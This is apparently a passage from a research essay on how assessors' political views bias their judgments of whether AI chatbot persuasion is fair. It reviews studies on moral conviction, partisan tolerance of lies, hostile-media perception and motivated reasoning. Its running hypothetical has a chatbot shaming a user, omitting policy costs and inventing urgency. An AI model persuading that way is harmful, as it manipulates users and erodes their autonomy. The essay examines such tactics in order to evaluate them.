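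A second experiment, with 123 students, used a much worse violation. The defendant was either executed after a proper trial or shot dead outside the courthouse by a victim's father before he could be tried. Students who knew he was guilty did not rate his death as significantly less fair when the father killed him. Students who knew he was innocent thought his death unfair in either case. Only those unsure of his guilt clearly preferred the trial. With about 20 students for each version of the story, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

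These ratings concern the fairness of the outcome. In the first experiment, Skitka and Houston also asked how fair the investigation and trial had been. The detective's lie explained 17 per cent of the variation in those answers, slightly more than the 14 per cent explained by the match between guilt and verdict. The students rated the procedure less fair when the detective lied, and they also rated it less fair when it led to the wrong verdict, whether or not it had been proper. An assessor of the minimum-wage transcript might likewise object to the remark about shame, and object more if the user ended up on the side the assessor opposes.

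Participants in these experiments could agree on the right verdict because they knew from the story who was guilty. Skitka and Houston also describe a survey about a case in which people disagreed over the right outcome. Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy, was rescued at sea after a wreck that killed his mother. His father in Cuba and his relatives in Miami both wanted custody, and American officials eventually seized him from the relatives' home in a dawn raid. Before the raid, Skitka and Mullen had asked a national sample how fairly the authorities were handling the case and how strongly they felt, on moral grounds, about how it should end. The strength of these moral feelings was the best predictor of how fair people thought the procedure had been when asked after the raid. Their earlier fairness ratings did not significantly improve the prediction.

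Napier and Tyler challenged this research in 2008, questioning whether moral convictions override procedural fairness when people judge decisions and choose whether to accept them. The dispute was partly about how to analyse the data. In *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*, Skitka and Mullen (2008) replied that moral convictions do override procedural fairness, and that how fair people think a procedure is before the decision has little or no effect on whether they accept the outcome or consider it fair. But they conceded that these earlier views sometimes predict how fair people consider the procedure after the decision, even among people with a moral stake in the result.

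That concession matters here because someone assessing a transcript is rating the procedure. Together with the 17 per cent in the trial experiment, it suggests that moral conviction distorts judgements of procedure but does not make them worthless. The stronger claim, that fair procedure hardly matters to people with a moral stake, applies mainly to whether they think the outcome is fair and are willing to accept it.

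It is less certain why conviction has this effect. Mullen and Skitka tested three explanations. People may look harder for flaws in a procedure when they think its result is wrong, as Edwards and Smith's readers did with unwelcome arguments. They may favour their own group. Or they may be angry. *Moral Spillovers* describes people responding to a threatening outcome with anger and lower ratings of both the outcome and the procedure. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2016), in *Morality and Justice*, add that people rely on signs of proper procedure when they don't know the right answer, whereas those who are sure of it can check whether the authorities reached it. On this account, an assessor who is undecided about the minimum wage has to look at how the chatbot behaved, but one with a firm moral view does not.

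### Deception in a shared cause

Opponents should agree more easily about deception than about other forms of manipulation, since almost everybody disapproves of lying. Researchers have studied whether voters hold political falsehoods to a consistent moral standard, most recently in *Moral justification for misinformation* (2025), a survey experiment conducted during the 2024 American presidential campaign.

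*Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views* (Flood, 2017) describes an earlier study by Allison Mueller and Linda Skitka. Participants read a monologue about federal funding for Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health services, and believed that it had aired on public radio. The researchers then told some of them that it was true and others that it was false, and asked how justified the speaker had been in delivering it. All participants valued honesty to some degree, but they were more accepting of a lie that served a moral goal they shared, and they condemned advocacy for the opposing view more harshly whether or not it was true.

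Galak and Critcher (2023), in *Who sees which political falsehoods as more acceptable and why*, varied the purpose of a lie to test whether approval of its goal matters beyond loyalty to one's own side. Liberal and conservative Americans read media reports that a politician had said something false. Both Republicans and Democrats found their own party's falsehoods more acceptable. They were most lenient when the falsehood advanced the party's declared policies, and less so when a politician had lied about their own past or had tried to stop eligible people from voting. Loyalty alone would not explain this difference, which suggests that people forgive a lie largely because they approve of what it is meant to achieve.

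People may also change the standard they apply. MIT Sloan's *Flexible morals* (2024) summarises six surveys by Minjae Kim, Oliver Hahl, Ethan Poskanzer and Ezra Zuckerman Sivan. The researchers showed American voters divisive statements by politicians and told them that fact-checkers had found the statements false. One was Donald Trump's claim that criminals and "unknown Middle Easterners" were travelling in a migrant caravan. Across five surveys, Trump's supporters rated such statements 3.65 out of 7 on average for being based on objective evidence, 0.9 points higher than non-supporters did. The gap was more than three times as large when they rated whether the statements were true, with supporters averaging 5.2 and non-supporters 2.2.

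The researchers also asked whether it mattered more that a statement be based on evidence or that it send the right message about American priorities. Democrats and Republicans both cared more about evidence when the speaker was from the other party, and this pattern was slightly stronger among Republicans. For a misleading claim that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, made about deaths from police brutality, the two parties' answers differed by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. Assessors who shift their standard in this way would consider a rule against misrepresentation irrelevant when their own side broke it, rather than apply it leniently.

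Effron and Helgason (2022), in *The Moral Psychology of Misinformation*, review research on people who recognise a claim as false and excuse it anyway. They give two explanations for why people do this more readily when the falsehood helps their own side. People may hold such lies to a lower moral standard, or they may think the *gist* of the lie is true. Someone who says that guns kill 500 Americans a day is exaggerating about fourfold, but a supporter of gun control may feel that the general point is true. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from a rating, since either would make a welcome falsehood seem less serious.

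In other experiments in the same review, participants judged a falsehood less harshly after imagining how it might have been true or might become true, and the effect was larger when the falsehood suited their politics. Participants also judged false headlines less unethical to share if they had seen them earlier in the study. That effect appeared whichever side the headline helped. But if assessors rated many transcripts that repeated one side's false claims more often than the other's, they might gradually become more lenient towards that side.

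### Whether it was a lie and whether it was acceptable

The result is different for the narrower question of whether a deceptive politician *lied*. *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, by Reins and Wiegmann, reports two preregistered experiments with 1,040 participants. The politician's party only weakly affected participants' willingness to call the deception a lie, whether the politician stated the falsehood outright or merely insinuated it.

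Participants expected a much stronger bias than there was. They thought their opponents' answers would depend heavily on the politician's party, and they overestimated the bias on their own side too. When assessors from opposing sides disagree about a transcript, each may therefore be too quick to blame the other's politics.

One reason for the difference may be that "lie" has a fairly definite meaning. People can decide that a politician knowingly said something false without deciding whether the cause was worth it, but when they judge whether a tactic was "acceptable", they will probably weigh the cause too. Results from an even more concrete task fit this explanation. In *Partisan Vision*, Americans looked for writing errors in a text that they believed a Democrat or a Republican had written. Democrats found an average of 9.7 errors in the supposed Democrat's text and 9.9 in the supposed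 Republican's, while Republicans found 8.4 and 8.1 respectively. Both gaps favour the reader's own party, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

The comparison between "lie" and "acceptable" is still indirect, because it is made across studies with different falsehoods and different participants. The surveys by Kim and colleagues come closer to a proper test, since the same people answered several questions about the same statements. The two camps differed much less on the question about objective evidence than on the question about truth. They still differed by almost a point on the evidence question, although everyone had just read that fact-checkers had rejected the claim.

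Asking whether someone lied also works best when the facts are settled. Reins and Wiegmann studied politicians who deceived on purpose. In ordinary cases, an assessor has to work out whether the statement was false and whether the speaker knew it, and Galak and Critcher found partisan bias at both steps. Their participants were more willing to dismiss reports of a falsehood as fake news, or to assume an honest mistake, when the politician was on their own side. An assessor who has to establish the facts without help could therefore reach a biased answer to "was it a lie?" without changing the definition of a lie.

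Checking only for lies misses a lot of manipulation. A chatbot arguing for a higher minimum wage could leave out small businesses and shame the user without lying. Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend judging nudges by general guidelines, such as whether the nudge is transparent. A similar list for persuasion could include whether the chatbot mentioned the policy's main cost and whether it suggested that only bad people disagree. Supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage would probably agree on these points more often than on whether the conversation was fair. They would still have to decide how serious each fault was, and supporters may be quicker to call the same faults minor.

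## How views of the persuader and of the new belief change the verdict

Assessors who agree about what a chatbot did may still disagree about why. They then rely partly on their opinion of the persuader. Similarly, participants in a study by Tannenbaum and colleagues thought better of a nudge when a president from their own side was behind it. Assessors often don't know who is behind a chatbot, and may guess from the side it argues for.

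### News coverage that both sides thought hostile

Most people feel that they see a political question as it really is, an assumption the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward called *naive realism*. People who assume this expect any reasonable person with the same facts to agree with them. When someone doesn't, they may conclude that the person is ignorant or biased by self-interest or ideology. Emily Pronin found that people notice such biases in others much more readily than in themselves. To an assessor who supports a higher minimum wage, a chatbot that argues for one seems to be explaining the facts, while a chatbot that argues against one seems to have an agenda.

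Naive realism implies that if two opponents each think the truth is entirely on their side, both will find an even-handed account slanted. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Much of the coverage was about Israel's responsibility for the deaths. Of the students, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and the rest had mixed or neutral feelings. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. Pro-Israeli students gave an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7. Each group also thought that the editors personally disagreed with it. This pattern is now known as the *hostile media effect*.

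Vallone and colleagues found evidence that pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students disagreed both about what the programmes contained and about whether it was a fair selection. Pro-Arab students estimated that 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students estimated 16 and 57 per cent. When the researchers adjusted for these differences in perceived content, the groups still disagreed about how biased the coverage was.

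Asking assessors to estimate how one-sided a chatbot was may therefore not settle an argument about its fairness, because their estimates will differ too.

Expertise may not help either. Students who considered themselves better informed about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. They were also more emotionally involved, and the two ratings were so closely correlated (0.74) that the researchers could not properly separate their effects. But the effect seems to occur only when people feel strongly. In earlier pilot studies, after the 1980 presidential election, Carter and Reagan supporters who rated particular news articles showed no general tendency to see bias against their own side. Few of them felt strongly about either candidate, and most regarded the election as a dead issue.

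These are ratings of bias, which is only part of legitimacy. A viewer can think a news report is slanted without thinking that it manipulates anyone. The closest case for a chatbot would be a user who asks for both sides of the minimum-wage debate and gets a balanced answer that both camps dislike. In the Beirut study, the two camps' averages fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, so their combined average, 4.8, is close to it. If the question had simply been how fair the coverage was, both camps would presumably have given low marks, and the combined average would have made balanced coverage look unfair.

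### Mistaking opponents for bots

People who distrust a message may also doubt that a human wrote it. *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023) reports four studies of this with 1,986 Americans. A social media *bot* is an account run by software that poses as a person. In the first study, Democrats and Republicans read liberal and conservative replies to tweets and rated each reply from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). The second used 16 real tweets, half from ordinary users and half from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll factory. The researchers treated the agency's tweets as bot output, although such operations also employ people to write posts.

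| Average bot rating | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| First study, liberal tweets | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| First study, conservative tweets | 4.39 | 3.82 |
| Second study, liberal tweets | 3.39 | 3.70 |
| Second study, conservative tweets | 4.17 | 3.85 |

Democrats were much more suspicious of conservative tweets than of liberal ones, while Republicans rated the two about equally. These ratings combine two effects, so they don't show that only Democrats were biased. The direction effect is the extra suspicion of conservative tweets when each party is given equal weight, and it was about 0.7 points in the first study and 0.5 in the second. People may have had good reason for this extra suspicion, since real political bots have mostly served conservative causes. The agreement effect, here the extra suspicion of tweets from the other side, was about 0.5 points in the first study and 0.3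 in the second.

In the second study, people could tell troll-factory tweets from human ones to some extent. The troll-factory tweets averaged 4.26 and the human ones 3.29, a difference about three times as large as the agreement effect. The partisan bias was just as strong for the human tweets as for the others.

In a third study, Republicans and Democrats rated whether tweets that had called an election fraudulent came from humans or bots, on a scale from 0 (definitely humans) to 100 (definitely bots). Republicans rated the pro-Trump tweets of 2020 at 43, and Democrats rated them at 59. The parties' ratings of the pro-Clinton tweets of 2016, 57 and 54, did not differ reliably.

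Other research finds partisan errors, though not always equally large on both sides. *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2020) reports an experiment with 656 people in which Republicans were worse at telling bots from humans and more likely to mistake conservative bots for people. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) includes a survey of 452 Twitter users, who tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents.

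In their fourth study, Schweitzer and colleagues examined how believing that a bot posted a tweet affects trust in its message. Democrats read a tweet praising the Republican senator Ted Cruz, and Republicans read one praising Joe Biden. On a seven-point scale, participants who thought a human had posted the tweet rated their trust in its message at 3.02, compared with 1.72 for those who thought a bot had. The second group had also seen a picture of many accounts posting the same tweet, so signs of a coordinated campaign may explain some of the difference.

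None of the four studies asked whether the tweets were a fair way to persuade people, but the studies are still relevant to legitimacy because a bot that poses as a person deceives its readers. An assessor who mistakes an opponent for a bot will therefore see deception where there was none.

### Chatbots suspected of taking sides

People talking to ChatGPT know that the persuader is a machine, but they may still wonder whether it favors a political side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much this matters to the people ChatGPT is trying to persuade. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had three turns to change each participant's mind.

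Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Democrats read about his million-dollar donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about his donations to Democrats. Both groups also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed. ChatGPT received the same instructions in every condition.

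Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28 per cent less persuasion (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 per cent. In another group, a warning that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a political side, made no detectable difference. People seem to have become more wary because they were told that ChatGPT favoured their opponents.

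After the strongest warning, participants stayed engaged. They wrote more and argued back more, much as Edwards and Smith's readers produced more objections to unwelcome conclusions. Persuasion also fell whether or not the mistaken belief was one that the participant's own party tends to hold. That suggests people were reacting to the source's supposed loyalty and not only to its conclusion. An assessor who has heard that a chatbot's maker supports the other party might search its transcripts for faults in the same way.

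That last step is an extrapolation, because DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants how persuasive ChatGPT had been and how far they trusted AI chatbots, but not whether it had treated them fairly. Someone who learns that a source is biased against them also has some reason to check its arguments more carefully. No group read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the experiment cannot show whether people are less guarded when they think a chatbot favours their party. Among participants who read no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, which fits survey ratings of chatbots' political slant.

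Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked questions much closer to legitimacy. They surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that wanted to talk to people about that issue. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an AI chatbot would do the talking and whether the aim was to inform people or change their minds.

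Using a chatbot lowered the campaign's acceptability by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and by 0.55 in Britain. An openly persuasive aim lowered it by similar amounts, 0.50 and 0.57, but the reasons seem to differ. The persuasive aim raised ratings of how much the campaign threatened people's freedom to hold their own opinions by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain, while using a chatbot raised them by only 0.19 and 0.27. But using a chatbot had the larger effect on agreement that "this kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate". Many people apparently think that machines shouldn't do political persuasion, whatever they say.

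These ratings do concern legitimacy, but participants were judging a kind of campaign in advance, not an actual conversation. The ratings also cannot show whether people judge a campaign differently when they agree with it, because every description said the campaign took a different position from the participant's own. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that the results might differ for a campaign on the participant's side. One hint that they would is that US participants with warmer feelings towards people who disagreed with them objected less to the use of AI, so some of the apparent dislike of chatbots may have been dislike of opponents. In Britain, warmth made no reliable difference.

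If assessors mark down AI persuaders equally in both directions, every score for a set of chatbot transcripts will be lower, but neither side will be favoured. The penalty becomes partisan when assessors don't know which persuaders are human, because they would suspect AI more often on the opposing side, going by the tweet studies, and mark that side down for it. This conjecture combines two separate findings, but it is a reason to tell assessors plainly whether the persuader was a machine.

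### Whether the new belief is the person's own

An assessor also has to decide whether the user worked out what they really think or just absorbed the chatbot's opinion, and the transcript is rarely enough to tell.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied a closely related judgment, what another person's *true self* is like. People commonly believe that everyone has a true self, a deepest and most authentic part of their personality. The researchers found that people generally think this true self is good, and that their own moral values influence what they think another person's is like. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of the studies with 803 Americans.

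In the more political of the two studies, participants read about eight people, four of whom had moved towards conservative values (for example, from atheism to religion) and four towards liberal ones (for example, from denying global warming to supporting the environment). Participants rated on a nine-point scale whether something deep within the person had always been calling them to change, so that their true self had now emerged. On average, liberals rated the liberal changes higher than the conservative ones (6.11 against 4.89), and conservatives rated the conservative changes higher than the liberal ones (6.63 against 5.57).

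The agreement effect is therefore about 1.1 points, and there was almost no direction effect. The gap between the two kinds of change was 1.9 points among people who called themselves extremely liberal and 1.5 among the extremely conservative. The two sets of changes were not exact opposites, and almost anyone would welcome one "liberal" change, from greed to generosity. But that broad appeal can't explain why liberals and conservatives ranked the sets in opposite orders.

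The effect was far larger than in the original study of 201 people, with a partial eta squared (a measure of how much variation an effect explains) of 0.35 compared with 0.04. Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent, whereas the original study made everyone choose between liberal and conservative. This option probably made the two groups that Lee and Feldman compared more clearly partisan.

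The other study they repeated used changes for better or worse that were not obviously tied to a political party. Participants chose whether each change came from the person's true self or from their "surface self", meaning "the things that this person learned from society or others". This is close to asking whether someone else put the idea there. In the story about alcoholism, about 65 per cent of those who read about a change for the better attributed it to the true self, compared with 35 per cent of those who read about a change for the worse. There was no reliable difference for the story about a romantic partner.

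Lee and Feldman then had participants rate, from 0 to 100, how much each change reflected the person's true self and, separately, their surface self. Good changes scored higher than bad ones for the true self (68 and 55), but about the same for the surface self (47 and 48). So participants thought a change they approved of was more authentic, but didn't think the person had learned it any less from others. Two assessors could therefore agree that the chatbot was responsible for the user's new belief and still disagree about whether the belief was now the user's own.

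Nobody in these stories persuades anyone, so the ratings measure perceived authenticity and don't directly measure whether the means were fair. The two are related, since rational persuasion, in the definition McKenna uses, requires a person to change their attitude because they recognise the reasons for it. A supporter of a higher minimum wage who thinks the user has discovered their real values will easily believe that the user recognised those reasons. An opponent who thinks the new belief is foreign to the user will want another explanation and can find one in the remark about shame.

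A 1992 experiment by the psychologist Jeffrey Pfeifer came closer to measuring how people judge the process itself. Students read the same account of a young man's indoctrination, except that the group he joined was the Moonies (members of the Unification Church), the Marines or a Catholic seminary. They judged his treatment more harshly when the group was the Moonies.

Pfeifer's result concerns legitimacy, but it does not measure an agreement effect, because Pfeifer varied the group's reputation and did not compare readers who supported the group with readers who opposed it. Most of the students probably shared a low opinion of the Moonies, and some may have filled gaps in the account with what they had heard about the church. An agreement effect would have appeared only if church members had also read the story and judged the Moonies' methods more kindly than the Marines'.

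## When a gap between opposing assessors is not bias

The students who judged the Moonies more harshly could reply that what they had heard about the church was evidence of what had probably happened to the young man. Assessors of persuasion transcripts also rely on background knowledge, because they have to compare a chatbot's claims with what they already believe to decide whether the claims were true and whether the chatbot was honest in making them. Assessors with different beliefs may therefore reach different verdicts even if none of them has reasoned badly. If this happens often, part of the agreement effect is not bias.

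### Two assessors and one statistic

Suppose the chatbot arguing for a higher minimum wage also tells the user that restaurant employment grew by 2 per cent in the year after a neighbouring region raised its minimum wage. Two assessors read this and cannot look the figure up. The first has read several studies that found few job losses, and is 80 per cent sure the figure is true. The second has read studies that found many job losses, and is 20 per cent sure. How likely should each assessor think it is that the chatbot is honest?

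Both assume that honest chatbots state true figures 90 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 50 per cent of the time. Before reading the transcript, both also think this chatbot is as likely to be honest as dishonest. If 100 honest and 100 dishonest chatbots each stated one figure, 140 of the figures would be true, and 90 of those would come from honest chatbots. A chatbot that has stated a true figure therefore has a 90/140, or 0.643, chance of being honest. The other 60 figures would be false, and only 10 of those would come from honest chatbots, so the chance after a false figure is 10/60, or 0.167.

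Neither assessor knows for certain whether the figure is true, so each averages the two chances, weighted by their own confidence in the figure:

- first assessor: (0.8 × 0.643) + (0.2 × 0.167) ≈ 0.55
- second assessor: (0.2 × 0.643) + (0.8 × 0.167) ≈ 0.26

This calculation assumes that the chatbot's statement doesn't change either assessor's confidence in the figure, which stays at 80 or 20 per cent. A fuller calculation would treat the statement as some evidence for the figure, but the assessor who began more confident would still think better of the chatbot.

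The two assessors made the same assumptions about chatbots and did the same arithmetic, and neither let what they hoped was true about wages affect the answer. A researcher who saw only their ratings would still find a gap of 0.29 in the direction that partisan bias predicts. Reliable statistics would close the gap, because both assessors should put the chance of honesty at 0.64 if they became certain that the figure was true, and at 0.17 if they became certain that it was false.

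The gap widens if the assessors also start with different opinions of the chatbot. Suppose the first thinks chatbots on this side of the debate are honest 70 per cent of the time, and the second thinks 30 per cent. The same calculation then gives 0.71 and 0.15. A defender can make almost any disagreement look reasonable by choosing suitable starting assumptions, which makes this objection hard to refute. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, calls the starting probability "an open door to personal bias".

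### The dispute over prior beliefs

In 1993 Jonathan Koehler ran two experiments on how prior beliefs influence judgments of evidence. In the first, as MacCoun describes it, he gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them research of low or high quality. They rated studies that matched their new beliefs more favourably, especially if those beliefs were strong. People have no party loyalty on an invented issue, so belief alone can apparently produce something very like an agreement effect.

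Koehler's second experiment tested scientists who disagreed about extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists (38 per cent replied) and 131 sceptics (30 per cent replied). Each received a report of an invented telepathy experiment. The reports varied in their results and in the quality of their methods, such as how well the experimenters had separated the sender from the receiver. Both groups rated experiments higher when the results agreed with their views. The sceptics did so more, though this difference was only marginally significant.

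A sceptic might well defend that rating by arguing that, if telepathy is almost certainly impossible, a positive result suggests that information leaked to the receiver in some ordinary way, even if the report describes separate rooms. MacCoun accepts that such a conclusion is defensible if the person soundly estimates what the evidence shows and consistently combines that estimate with their prior belief. But he thinks much of the research shows people making errors in the estimate itself.

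In a passage that MacCoun quotes, Lord, Ross and Lepper objected that the students in their capital punishment experiment used the evidence to strengthen the same belief that had justified evaluating the two studies differently. Even they did not think the uneven evaluation itself was the main mistake. The second wage assessor could make the same mistake as the students. Doubting the restaurant figure is a reason to doubt the chatbot's honesty, but the assessor would be counting the same doubt twice if they then treated the chatbot's supposed dishonesty as a new reason to doubt the figure.

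The question became a public dispute when Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, criticised the meta-analysis of 51 samples by Ditto and colleagues. They argued that the effect it measured was "not, in fact, an irrational bias", and that discussing bias makes no sense without standards of accuracy and consistency. On this view, people reason properly when they trust new information less if it conflicts with what they know.

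Ditto, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied by separating two steps in Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. The meta-analysts agree that prior beliefs should affect the final odds. But Bayes' theorem contains no rule for setting the likelihood ratio, and someone who sets it by asking whether the evidence fits their existing belief will dismiss even excellent evidence against it and, at the extreme, could never correct a mistaken belief. For this reason, the meta-analysts left out studies that measured only people's general attitudes after reading the evidence, and kept those in which people rated the evidence, policy or conduct itself.

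This is a good answer to anyone who rejects evidence simply because it is unwelcome, but it does not show that either wage assessor is at fault. They agree on the likelihoods, 90 and 50 per cent, but disagree about whether the figure is true. When assessors don't know whether a source is honest, its claims are one of the few clues they have.

The reply is more convincing about particular judgments. In studies from the meta-analysis, people were more likely to accept an ambiguous ballot mark as a valid vote if it favoured their candidate. They thought the same dirty campaign trick was more wrong when the other party used it, and they were more likely to see intimidation in a video of a protest if they opposed its cause. Ditto and colleagues grant that someone might reasonably expect more dirty tricks from the other party, but that expectation is no reason to consider an identical trick dirtier.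 They also concede to their critics that people who know little about a policy can sensibly rely on the endorsement of a party they trust.

They also asked 401 Americans whether findings of this type showed bias. Over 90 per cent said yes for each of four patterns, including 98 per cent for rating a study's methods by its conclusion. Most people evidently share the researchers' standard, but how most people use the word "bias" doesn't determine whether a judgment is irrational.

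### Experiments that try to separate motive from belief

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) explains why the most common experiments can't settle whether a gap in ratings reflects political motivation. In an *outcome-switching* design, participants read about identical research methods that lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In a *party-cue* design, they read identical information endorsed by either a friendly or an opposing source. The experimenter then attributes any difference in ratings to political motivation. That inference is sound only if the switch affects ratings solely through motivation, a condition called *excludability*. But a new conclusion may also be more or less plausible to the reader, and a new source more or less credible. Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because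 the same switch can change both motivation and plausibility or credibility.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the *observational equivalence problem*. They imagine a climate sceptic who rejects a scientific report on human-caused warming and accepts a news article about a "climate hoax". The sceptic may want to remain a sceptic, or may want the truth but distrust scientists and trust the news outlet. The resulting belief is the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. In the wage example, official employment statistics would bring two truth-seeking assessors closer to agreement, provided both trusted the office that published them. Druckman and McGrath conclude that motivated reasoning is difficult to identify, not that it is rare.

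Experimenters can do better by separating what people want from what they believe. An earlier study by Tappin, summarised by PsyPost, used the 2016 American presidential election, in which some Trump supporters expected Clinton to win and some Clinton supporters expected Trump to win. People changed their expectations most when a poll favoured the candidate they *wanted* to win. The study found little sign that they gave extra weight to polls that confirmed what they already expected.

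In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) created the loyalty themselves, in two experiments with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, after a sham personality test that supposedly showed where they belonged. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false, such as that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

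Participants were randomly assigned to teams, so the teams did not differ in what they knew about either country. But participants accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that favoured the other. Being on Team Spain is no evidence about Nobel prizes, so prior belief cannot justify this gap. The experiments show that loyalty alone can distort judgments of truth, but not how much of the gap between real Democrats and Republicans it causes, since those groups differ in both loyalty and knowledge.

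Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the order in which people receive information. In the simplest case, where the two items are independent evidence, someone who learns which party endorses a proposal and also reads a reason for or against it should update like this:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio of the endorsement + log likelihood ratio of the reason

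Evidence adds up to the same total in any order, so a rational person should reach the same final belief whether they learn of their party's endorsement before or after reading the arguments about a proposal. Someone motivated to side with their party would not. If they already know their party supports the proposal, they can skim past the reasons against it, whereas if they learn of the endorsement afterwards, they have already read those reasons with an open mind.

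In the first of two studies, 1,500 Americans considered six real ballot proposals, such as a Colorado plan for ranked-choice voting. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present either side as the Democratic or the Republican one. As is typical, participants rated reasons that agreed with their initial view higher than reasons that didn't, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other raised their support for a proposal by about 12 percentage points. But seeing the endorsement first did not increase its effect. The estimated difference was slightly negative, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about one point.

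In the second study, another 1,500 people had to write an argument for or against each of three such proposals, with a bonus for persuasiveness. The researchers chose the side at random and revealed it either before or after participants read four pieces of information. Among those who learned their side afterwards, arguing in favour instead of against raised final support by 7.1 points. Learning it beforehand added another 4.7 points to this effect. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may distort people's reading of evidence more than party loyalty does.

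The order test can miss bias. These proposals had little partisan history, and an assessor may care much more about the minimum wage than about ranked-choice voting. As Little and Nunnari acknowledge, the test also can't detect a motive that shapes someone's prior belief but not how they handle new information. That may partly explain why party endorsements produced no order effect when an arbitrary team was enough to change judgments of truth. The tasks also differed. The teams judged bare factual statements, often with little to go on besides a guess, while the voters had arguments to read.

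For now, the evidence supports the view that motive explains part of the usual gap, but how large a part is unknown. The arguing result also suggests caution about asking assessors to write a case for or against a chatbot, since this might make them more partisan than evaluating it would, though nobody in these studies judged persuasion. Researchers could test for motive in legitimacy judgments by telling half the assessors who runs the chatbot before they read the transcript and the other half afterwards. If the order changed the final verdicts, differences in knowledge would be an unlikely explanation.

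### What prior belief can excuse in a transcript

The objection is strongest for the parts of a legitimacy judgment that depend on factual claims. An assessor who has read a lot about wages has reason to think the restaurant figure is true or false, and therefore that the chatbot was more or less honest. Two assessors who disagree about this may both be blameless.

Their opinions about wages have no such bearing on whether the chatbot used guilt, since both can read the transcript's sentence about decent people being ashamed. The same is true of false urgency. Suppose the chatbot mentions that a petition stays open until June, then later urges the user to sign it tonight because there will be no other chance. Supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage have the same evidence that this urgency is false. If only opponents notice it, their knowledge of economics cannot explain the difference.

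They might still disagree about whether the user *deserved* to feel guilty, but that moral disagreement should not stop either from recording that the chatbot tried to shame the user. The silence about small businesses is a harder case, because how misleading it seems will reasonably depend on how many businesses the assessor thinks the policy would harm.

When the facts are settled, people have less need to rely on their prior beliefs. This may be why party had so little effect on judgments about lying in Reins and Wiegmann's experiments.

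Even for factual claims, prior belief justifies less of the gap between opposing assessors than it may seem to. In a 1977 experiment that MacCoun describes, Mahoney asked specialists in behaviour modification to review a manuscript whose methods were always the same but whose results varied. The manuscript contained an unplanned typographical error, which reviewers were more likely to notice if the results went against their views. Assessors who check only the figures they doubt will likewise find errors mostly on the opposing side. Even if every error they report is real, the total will make that side look less accurate than it is. Assessors can reasonably be more suspicious of a surprising figure, but a fair comparison requires checking both sides' figures equally.

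Yes-or-no verdicts create another kind of blameless gap. Assessors who agree on the probability that a chatbot manipulated the user may still disagree about how much proof they need before they condemn it. On the simple rule that MacCoun gives, the required probability is

*p*\* = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

where *A* is how bad it would be to condemn a fair chatbot and *B* is how bad it would be to clear a manipulative one. Someone who thinks the first error three times as bad as the second should condemn only above 0.75, and someone with the opposite view should condemn above 0.25. If both put the probability of manipulation at 0.5, one clears the chatbot and the other condemns it.

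MacCoun points out that different standards of proof can justify different verdicts but not different readings of the evidence, so asking assessors for a probability instead of a verdict would remove this source of disagreement. This does not justify applying a strict standard to chatbots on one's own side and a loose one to the rest. The obvious reason for doing so, that one's own side has the better cause, concerns the outcome of persuasion rather than the fairness of the process.

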